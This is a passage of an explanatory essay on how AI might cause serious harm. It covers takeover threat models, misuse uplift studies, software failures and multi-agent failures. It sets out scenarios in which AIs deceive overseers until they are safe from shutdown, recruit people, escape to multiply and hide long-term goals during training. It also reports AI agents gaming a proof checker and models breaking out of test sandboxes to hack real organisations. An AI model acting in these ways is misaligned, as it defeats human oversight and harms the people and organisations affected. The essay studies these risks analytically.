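2. The copies do the work of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders, which makes it possible to run still more copies.
3. The AI population grows into the billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one.
4. The AIs obtain property and computers that people cannot shut down, and build up enough military strength there to defeat everyone else.

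Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about those people, even though they couldn't physically touch anything on Earth. Like those people, AIs could recruit human allies and operate machines remotely.

People could try to switch the AIs off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects them to behave well until they were safe from shutdown. By then, companies and governments might depend on them, and AIs might already be operating robots and weapons. Rival countries having their own AIs would not protect people if the AIs on all sides cooperated. He also thinks that running only a few human-level AIs might not be safe, because one that escaped could use the world's spare computing power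 to multiply.

The fourth step is the most speculative, as Karnofsky acknowledges. AIs would also need electricity, repairs and new computer chips, which people provide. Until robots could do that work, AIs that killed or imprisoned everyone would soon break down. But conquerors usually keep conquered people working, and AIs could do the same.

Karnofsky's argument shows that AIs might overpower humanity even if none of them meets the individual standard. But by its third step, the AIs rival humanity in both numbers and resources, so the argument doesn't show that they could win while weaker than humanity as a whole. To do that, they would need much of humanity to stay out of the fight or take their side.

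### Divided people and divided AIs

Humans have never all acted together, even against threats to everybody. Suppose people control 100 units of some important resource, such as factories, and AIs control 10. If people with 10 units side with the AIs, people with 75 stay out and people with 15 resist, the AIs' side has 20 units against 15. Conflicts depend on more than how much each side has, but the AIs would not have to match all of humanity's resources to outmatch the people who resisted.

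Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit people through deception, threats and genuine promises of better treatment later. AIs could also pay people for help. Someone who rents out a warehouse rarely asks what the tenant ultimately wants, and may never learn that the tenant is working for an AI.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in tests of AI persuasion usually have little at stake. In one test, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. But even if the prediction is correct, AIs could still recruit many people by paying them well, because those people would be acting in what they take to be their own interests.

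AIs might be divided too. When some AI agents cheated a faulty proof checker, others tried to alert the organisers. AIs from rival companies may have different goals and little reason to trust each other. An AI invited to join a plot could not easily tell whether the invitation came from another AI or from a human investigator. If AIs had a reliable way to check each other's intentions, people could probably use it too. Copies of one model are more likely to share a goal than AIs from different companies, so an alliance of AIs is more plausible if most of the world uses the same model.

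### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

History offers some evidence that a small group can overpower a much larger one. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec Empire fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, with 168 men. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses both cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), along with that of Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Portugal was tiny, and Europe had no obvious technological lead over India or the Middle East.

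Disease helped Cortés and Pizarro enormously. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the emperor whose forces had just driven the Spaniards out of the capital. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor, and two of his sons had then fought a civil war to succeed him. Kokotajlo guessed in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, written before he had read much of the history, that disease mattered in Peru mainly because it left fewer native troops and set off this war. He also guessed that guns mattered less than steel armour, horses and steel weapons. Disease explains much less of Afonso's success, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans.

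Local allies mattered at least as much. The Aztecs ruled many cities that resented paying tribute, and had never conquered their neighbour Tlaxcala. By the final siege of the Aztec capital, tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers were fighting alongside a few hundred Spaniards.

Because the conquerors had local allies, the conquests are weaker evidence that a few hundred people can defeat millions, but stronger evidence that an outsider can exploit a divided society. The Tlaxcalans defeated their old rival and then became subjects of the Spanish crown. People who helped an AI against their own rivals could likewise end up under its control.

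The comparison has several weaknesses. The Spaniards did not plan the epidemics, and an AI could not count on similar luck. The conquistadors could also get reinforcements and supplies from an established empire. Kokotajlo chose three expeditions that succeeded, but others failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived.

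The written record is also biased. Matt Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, that the Spaniards presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they fought. The Spaniards also had good reason to exaggerate their own part in the conquest.

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion. The conquests contradict the general rule that a group must be stronger than a whole society to take control of it, but we cannot infer from them how likely an AI would be to succeed or how large an advantage it would need.

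### Whether people can limit an AI's power

An AI more capable than all of humanity might still lack the means to overpower it. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe loss of control in two steps, in which AI first turns its capability into power and then uses that power against people's interests. They think people who fear superintelligence have largely given up on preventing the first step, and so concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on preventing the first step.

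Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what it needs for its job. For example, an AI that pays a company's bills might control a single account with a daily spending limit of $10,000. That limit could hold even if the AI were better at finance than anyone alive. Companies can also monitor AIs, make their actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop them when something goes wrong.

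Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust AI gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible robs the shop, its owners will redesign it long before they put it in charge of a factory. And because people can use AI themselves, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who have its help.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that he expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. He expects predictions about what AI can't do to be irrelevant to the resulting systems. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

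A cleverer AI does not automatically get a larger bank account, but it may be better at getting around the limits on the account it has. The flaws that AI has found in Linux suggest that much of the software people would use to contain AI has flaws too. But defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before an attacker does.

People may also remove the limits themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a person must approve everything an AI does, the person often approves without checking, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They think markets and regulation can correct this, and cite the self-driving car company Cruise, which was less cautious than its rival Waymo and fell behind partly because it lost its licence. But they admit neither markets nor regulators have worked well for social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm. If AIs gained power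 through thousands of small decisions to trust them, it might be similarly hard to tell which decision was the mistake.

Gradual trust works poorly against an AI that hides its intentions, just as it would against a cashier who handles the till perfectly for years while planning to rob the safe. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect an AI's internal workings, which no employer can do with a cashier. The value of inspection depends on how well developers understand what they find.

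Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it raises problems of its own. This is the largest gap for the question of overpowering humanity, since an AI that already operated weapons would have much less power left to acquire. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't show they will keep resembling those of earlier technologies.

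Strong controls could therefore prevent a highly capable AI from becoming powerful, but only as long as people maintained them and the AI found no way around them.

### How much better strategy would help

An AI with some power might try to gain more by planning further ahead than people can. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), doubt that this would give it a decisive advantage. They distinguish short-term AI, which produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, from long-term AI, which pursues strategies over years. Both could be highly capable, but people competing with long-term AI would have short-term AI to help them. Barak and Edelman suggest imagining two companies that both use AI engineers, one run by a human chief executive and the other by an AI.

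They expect the AI executive to have little advantage, because better thinking helps less with predictions further into the future, as in weather forecasting. The same may be true of plans that depend on how millions of people will react. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained forecasters at predicting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant people with modern training, data and tools, whose abilities are not fixed by biology.

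Barak and Edelman cite cognitive tests of Swedish men entering the army as evidence that leadership depends less on raw intelligence. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

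However, the test scores show who gets such jobs, and getting one may depend on family and connections as well as talent. Executives of large companies also scored higher than those of companies with 10 to 24 employees, who were only 0.4 above average. The differences among all these people are small compared with the possible gap between a person and a superintelligence.

Barak and Edelman add that it may be hard to train an AI to follow long plans. If an AI gets a reward only at the end of a 500-step plan, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, fewer than one attempt in 100 will reach the reward. AI has since completed long software projects, but people can test a program piece by piece, which they cannot do with a ten-year strategy.

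An AI might not need such a strategy. It could take one useful step at a time and change its plans as events unfolded, much as Cortés did. Unpredictable events would trouble its opponents too, and might favour whichever side reacted faster. A reader of the essay pointed out that an AI would need only one strategy that people could not counter, so Barak and Edelman would have to be right about every possible strategy.

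A commenter on *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, a copy of the essay on another forum, objects that better long-range planning is only one route to a takeover. An AI might acquire a long-term goal by accident during training. It would then have a reason to do well at every short task its developers set, so that they would not change the goal. People could mistake it for a harmless short-term AI.

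### Whether early failures would protect people

Some sceptics argue that AIs would try to seize power too early and fail. All complex software has bugs, and all people have blind spots. Training removes the faults that affect an AI's usual work, but the AI would have had no practice at taking over the world. It would also have to test parts of its plan, because nobody can predict exactly how people or new machines will behave. Each test would take time and might alert somebody.

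Waiting would also be risky for the AI. If developers were about to release a more capable AI with different goals, the older one might have to act soon or lose its chance. A failed attempt, even one that killed many people, could lead governments to restrict AI and pay for much more safety research, so the next AI would face better defences.

Whether failed attempts protect people depends on how fast people learn from them. If ten successive AIs each had a 5% chance of overpowering everyone, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40%. If people learned enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance, the total would be only about 10%. If AIs improved faster than people's defences, it would be more than 40%.

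People might not learn much from AI failures. A commenter on *AI will change the world but won't take it over* expects most people to ignore most of the failures that are supposed to make them take the problem seriously, and compares this with the slow response to decades of evidence about climate change. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

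AIs may also be less clumsy at gaining power than the sceptics expect. Companies want AI that can plan, negotiate, find security flaws and run large organisations. These skills would all help an AI gain power, and an AI that was good at them would have had plenty of practice.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to analyse arguments about AI risk in podcast interviews. They found that disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can currently do, but they disagree about how fast its capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, whereas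 Yampolskiy argues that people could not recover from extinction.

### Whether an AI would try

An AI that could overpower humanity would not necessarily try to. Karnofsky sets aside the question of whether it would. Answering that question requires a separate argument about what goals AIs will have, because we can't infer the answer from the number of copies or the history of Mexico. If there were a 50% chance that developers would build an AI able to overpower humanity, and a 10% chance that such an AI would try, the chance of both would be 5%.

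The usual argument for expecting an AI to try to overpower everyone is that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to cure a disease could do more with more money and computers, and could do nothing if people switched it off. This is a reason to want some power, but not a reason to take all of it. Most people want money, but very few try to own everything. An AI that wants to make a reasonable number of paperclips by Friday would gain nothing from a war with humanity. The danger is greater if an AI wants as much of something as possible, or will accept any means of getting it.

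Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers estimated in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled whether it would hit. Questions about AI's goals may be harder to settle, because developers keep building new systems and a result about one may not apply to the next.

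Karnofsky thinks people should worry before anyone has settled the question, because hardly anything else on Earth could end civilisation even if it tried. A person or government that wanted power could also direct a capable AI to help get it, even if the AI didn't want power for itself.

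## How less capable systems can cause serious harm through misuse and error

An AI can cause serious harm without meeting either the individual or the collective standard, and so can software that nobody would call intelligent. One program on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner was designed only to push the nose down when it rose too high. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a sensor gave false readings and the program repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

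### What makes harm possible

How much harm a system can do depends on its capability, but also on:

- how strong the weakest defence against it is
- what people have given it access to
- how often it acts
- how quickly people can stop its mistakes

An attacker needs only one flaw to break in. Suppose a hospital has 100 computers, and each has a 1% chance of having a flaw that the attacker's AI can find. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The AI doesn't need to be better at security than the hospital's staff to find a flaw they missed.

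The harm a system could cause can depend more on what it controls than on how intelligent it is. A chess engine that beats every human can only choose chess moves, while a simple program that controls an insulin pump could kill the patient by giving the wrong dose.

Rare mistakes become common when a system acts often. Suppose an AI pays bills and sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. If it makes ten payments a day, it will make a mistake about once every three years. If it makes a million payments a day, it will make 100 mistakes a day. If nobody notices for a month, about 3,000 payments will go to the wrong account.

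Serious harm ranges from the death of one person to the deaths of thousands or more. The boundaries in this table are arbitrary, but they make cases easier to compare.

| Grade | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal harm | None | A thief empties a pension account |
| Individual deaths | 1 to 9 | A drunk driver kills a family |
| Major disaster | 10 to 999 | The two 737 MAX crashes |
| Mass casualties | 1,000 or more | Someone deliberately starts a deadly epidemic |

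### How small chances add up

Uplift is how much an AI increases what a person or organisation can do. If many people want to do harm, uplift can make them much more dangerous as a group, even though each of them will still probably fail. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose one person in a million would attempt to cause mass casualties. In a world of 8 billion, that is 8,000 people. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.08, so there is about an 8% chance that anyone succeeds. If AI raised each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected number would be 8, and at least one success would be almost certain. But about 999 of every 1,000 attempts would still fail, so a researcher who watched a few dozen attempts would probably see no effect.

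Safeguards would have to be very reliable to cancel this out. If AI companies denied help to 90% of the attackers, the other 800 would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance each, and the expected number of successes would be about 0.87. If the companies denied help to 99%, the expected number would be about 0.16, still twice the figure without AI.

The 8,000 people would differ in ability. Suppose ten of them were trained biologists who each had a 1 in 100 chance without AI. Together they would account for 0.1 expected successes, more than the other 7,990 people combined, so doubling their chances would add more risk than doubling everyone else's. Trials with novices therefore cannot establish how dangerous AI is, though they can show whether it makes new abilities available to a very large number of people.

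### Trials of biological uplift

Biological weapons get the most attention because a disease that spreads from person to person could cause mass casualties even if the people who released it had few resources. By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models. But somebody who can get good answers from a chatbot may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

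AI helps novices with tasks they can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, the two groups did about equally well on a set of longer virology tasks.

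Researchers have found less uplift from AI in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a basic procedure with either an AI model or only the internet. The study had just ten participants and found no significant difference between the two groups.

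In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants received no training beyond laboratory safety.

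Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn some laboratory skills best by watching.

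Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about a quarter. In the invented example, even the upper figure would raise the expected number of successes only from 0.08 to 0.21.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They also warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

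Bad advice may explain part of the weak result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. One task required people to choose materials and a method at a computer before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle.

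But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 41% of them succeeded. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the others, so better advice might not have given everyone a 41% chance. The reanalysis is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but only another trial could measure how much.

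### Developers' assessments of biological risk

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It meets the higher one if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

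In September 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 and could not say with full confidence whether the model met the lower threshold, but it applied the matching protections. With those protections, it considered the risk of catastrophe from known kinds of weapon "low, but still not negligible". It concluded that the model did not meet the higher threshold.

Part of the evidence came from experts who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

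The model sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or presented guesses as real figures. People who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others included them in their plans. Experts may therefore gain more from AI than novices do, at least until the errors become rarer.

AI can also help people work outside their specialty. In another exercise, five biologists, working with AI experts, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialists scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one specialist team on every measure. The task was harmless, but people with bad intentions could fill gaps in their knowledge in the same way.

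Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes similar results for the version that followed in November. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in the time without the model. But no plan has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not meet the higher threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have met it.

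These assessments are informative because Anthropic can test its models without safeguards, which outsiders rarely can. However, the company is judging products that it wants to sell. The ratings also don't measure how likely an attack is. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know how many people would attempt one and how skilled they were. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such tests are from measuring real-world risk.

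The low estimate of risk also depends on the safeguards. Anthropic thinks that without them an earlier model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Safeguards can fail for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. That does not mean that any contractor asked about weapons, but the filters would not have stopped one who did.

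### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Real misuse is much easier to find in cybersecurity, where attackers need no laboratory. Such misuse does not require the most advanced AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks between December 2025 and August 2026 by people who used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no such attacks with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

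A suspected Russian espionage group used AI to do much of the work in a campaign against more than 20 organisations, many of them connected to Ukraine's government or its supply of military drones. People chose the targets and adjusted the AI's instructions. The group stole emails from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

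Criminals used AI to steal data and demand payment to keep it private. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They broke into a software company and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers. They also gained access to an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They completed one theft within hours of first breaking in.

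Anthropic concludes that AI has largely removed the advantage in labour and tools that states used to have over individual attackers. The cases only partly support this, because Anthropic selected the most notable ones it had detected and could not observe what the same attackers would have done without AI. Some of the criminals belonged to a group already known for large thefts.

The known harms from these attacks were non-lethal: theft, extortion and espionage. An attack could kill people if it disabled a hospital or a power grid. The criminals claimed they could control electric car chargers in the homes of one energy company's customers, but a claim by extortionists is weak evidence.

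Anthropic also caught a group in northern Yemen using its models in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The company's filters blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

Newer models can do more without human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had found that its previous models could discover flaws but not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, so the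 rating doesn't show how much of this an ordinary customer could get it to do.

### Errors by simple software

Software can also do great harm when nobody intends any. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed a new program on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. When the market opened, old code on that server kept sending orders to the market because it didn't track when customers' orders had been filled. It sent millions of orders in 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

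The program was not intelligent, but it had direct access to the stock market and acted thousands of times a minute. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before trading began, and nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The incident killed nobody, but it nearly bankrupted the company.

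An error can last much longer if the people in charge deny it exists. In 1999, the British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, which sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. Over the next 16 years, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, mostly of theft or false accounting, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Some went to prison, and many lost their savings or homes.

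Although Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could not arrest anyone, it did harm because the Post Office trusted its figures more than the branch managers it accused, and because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody showed otherwise. Branch managers could rarely show this because the Post Office controlled the evidence. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of false shortfalls in Horizon's accounts. If so, this was a major disaster, even though each death happened separately and no single error killed more than a few people.

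### Errors by AI agents

An AI agent can choose its own steps, so it can do damage in ways its operators did not foresee. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked another company (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026).

Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into an organisation's real systems. According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), one model got into an organisation's live database, another published malicious software that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

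The models had more access than anyone intended, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a configuration mistake in a test environment that another organisation supplied. Anthropic had also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards to see what they could do. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

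Three break-ins in 141,000 tests is a rate of one in 47,000, or about 21 per million. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, because these models had no cybersecurity safeguards and were taking part in hacking tests. But developers run agents so often that even very rare failures are likely to happen.

Some of the failures also took a long time to discover. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed and that had gone unnoticed since January. These break-ins are established facts because the companies themselves disclosed them, and the harm they reported was non-lethal.

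### The chatbot lawsuits

A chatbot that can only talk may still harm people by what it says. Users and bereaved families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions or suicide and that the company did not build in adequate safeguards. In August 2025, for example, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide. He had talked to ChatGPT about killing himself. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and has added parental controls.

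These allegations are unproven. Even if everyone agrees on what the chatbot told a user, it can be hard to establish whether that caused a death. About 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, so a product with a billion users will have had many who died by suicide, whether or not it contributed. Courts would have to examine each person's conversations and circumstances to determine whether it did.

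If the allegations are true, the harm includes individual deaths. Such deaths could add up to a major disaster without any single event alarming the public, as may have happened with the deaths connected with Horizon.

### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, and sometimes they get it first. In June 2026 Anthropic gave defenders early access to its stronger model, Mythos 5, so they could secure critical software. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the latest version. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

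Finding flaws before attackers do can help a great deal. If the hospital with 100 computers used AI to remove 90% of its flaws, each computer's chance of having a flaw would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that an attacker could get in would fall from 63% to about 10%.

But a repair protects only those who install it. Suppose the hospital takes 30 days to install an update, and attackers need 25 days to work out how to exploit the flaw that the update fixes. The hospital is then in danger for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is in danger for 29 days unless it installs the update sooner. A large technology company can probably use AI to install updates faster, but a small hospital may have equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports, or nobody to do the work. AI could therefore make the best-defended organisations safer while making others more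 vulnerable.

Defending against a new disease takes longer than defending against a computer attack. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate millions. Preventing a biological attack is therefore especially important.

The physical difficulty of biology slows attackers too. An AI can explain a procedure, but someone still has to obtain the materials and carry it out, and novices often failed in the trial by Hong and colleagues. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. Novices can also gain experience, and most people in the trial learned to grow cells within eight weeks, even without AI.

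The failure rates are good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to make biological weapons. They are much weaker evidence about the AI of late 2026, and almost no evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills. They are also no reassurance about cyberattacks, which involve no laboratory work. The best reason for optimism about cyberattacks is that defenders have AI too, but this mainly helps organisations that can act on what the AI finds.

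Neither argument does much to address the risk of accidents. Knight Capital had no attacker to outpace, and the people accused on the basis of Horizon's figures needed a way to challenge those figures, not better security. Limits on a system's access, such as those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would often help more. A cap on the total value of trades could have stopped Knight's program long before the loss reached $460 million.

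## How many ordinary systems can cause serious harm together

Knight Capital lost its money because one program malfunctioned. Serious harm can also happen when every program does what its owner wants, if the programs react badly to each other, share a weakness, or together replace the people an institution depends on. These programs may be no better than people at the work, only faster or cheaper.

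### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in American share prices. It used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value rose and fell with the shares of large companies. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the minute before, whatever the price. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, and the trade publication FOW, in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, quote the official account of what followed:

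1. The program began selling at 2:32 p.m. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second.
2. These firms avoid holding many contracts for long, so their computers soon sold them on, often to each other. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200.
3. All this trading raised the volume, which told the fund's program to sell faster. If the market trades 50,000 contracts in a minute, 9% is 4,500. If computers pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, 9% is 9,000, although no new buyer has appeared.
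4. By 2:45 p.m. buyers had almost vanished. Their remaining offers came to less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

The exchange's computers then halted trading for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares, which had fallen by nearly 1,000 points, ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). But more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

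Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Firms that buy and resell within the day together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. An inspector who tested one of their programs alone would probably have found nothing wrong with it. The fund's program was designed worse, because it ignored prices, but it also followed its instructions.

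A 14-second panic is too short for people to intervene, so the protection has to be automatic. A five-second halt worked because a market, unlike a power grid, can safely stop for five seconds.

### When nobody in a team checks the whole

Trading programs reacted too readily to each other. Teams of AI agents can fail in a less noticeable way, when each agent does its own part and none checks the result.

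*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine (a manager and eight programmers) running on the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to prioritize either saving lives or staying within budget.

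The researchers ran each version about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models seemed to make less safe teams in the first task, but the pattern was different in a second task, where agents had to build a program that recommends popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who had tested only single agents could not have predicted either result.

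Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours shrank the difference to 4 points, so they account for 84% of it. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently helped explain the gap for only one model.

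An agent that does only its own part is not necessarily misbehaving, since developers usually want agents to stay within their instructions. Letting the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably solve the problem. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager first write down the safety requirements and to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any agent's work.

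All five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had found a gap. The study therefore shows how a team can be less safe than its members, but not how often that happens.

### Agents that work for different people

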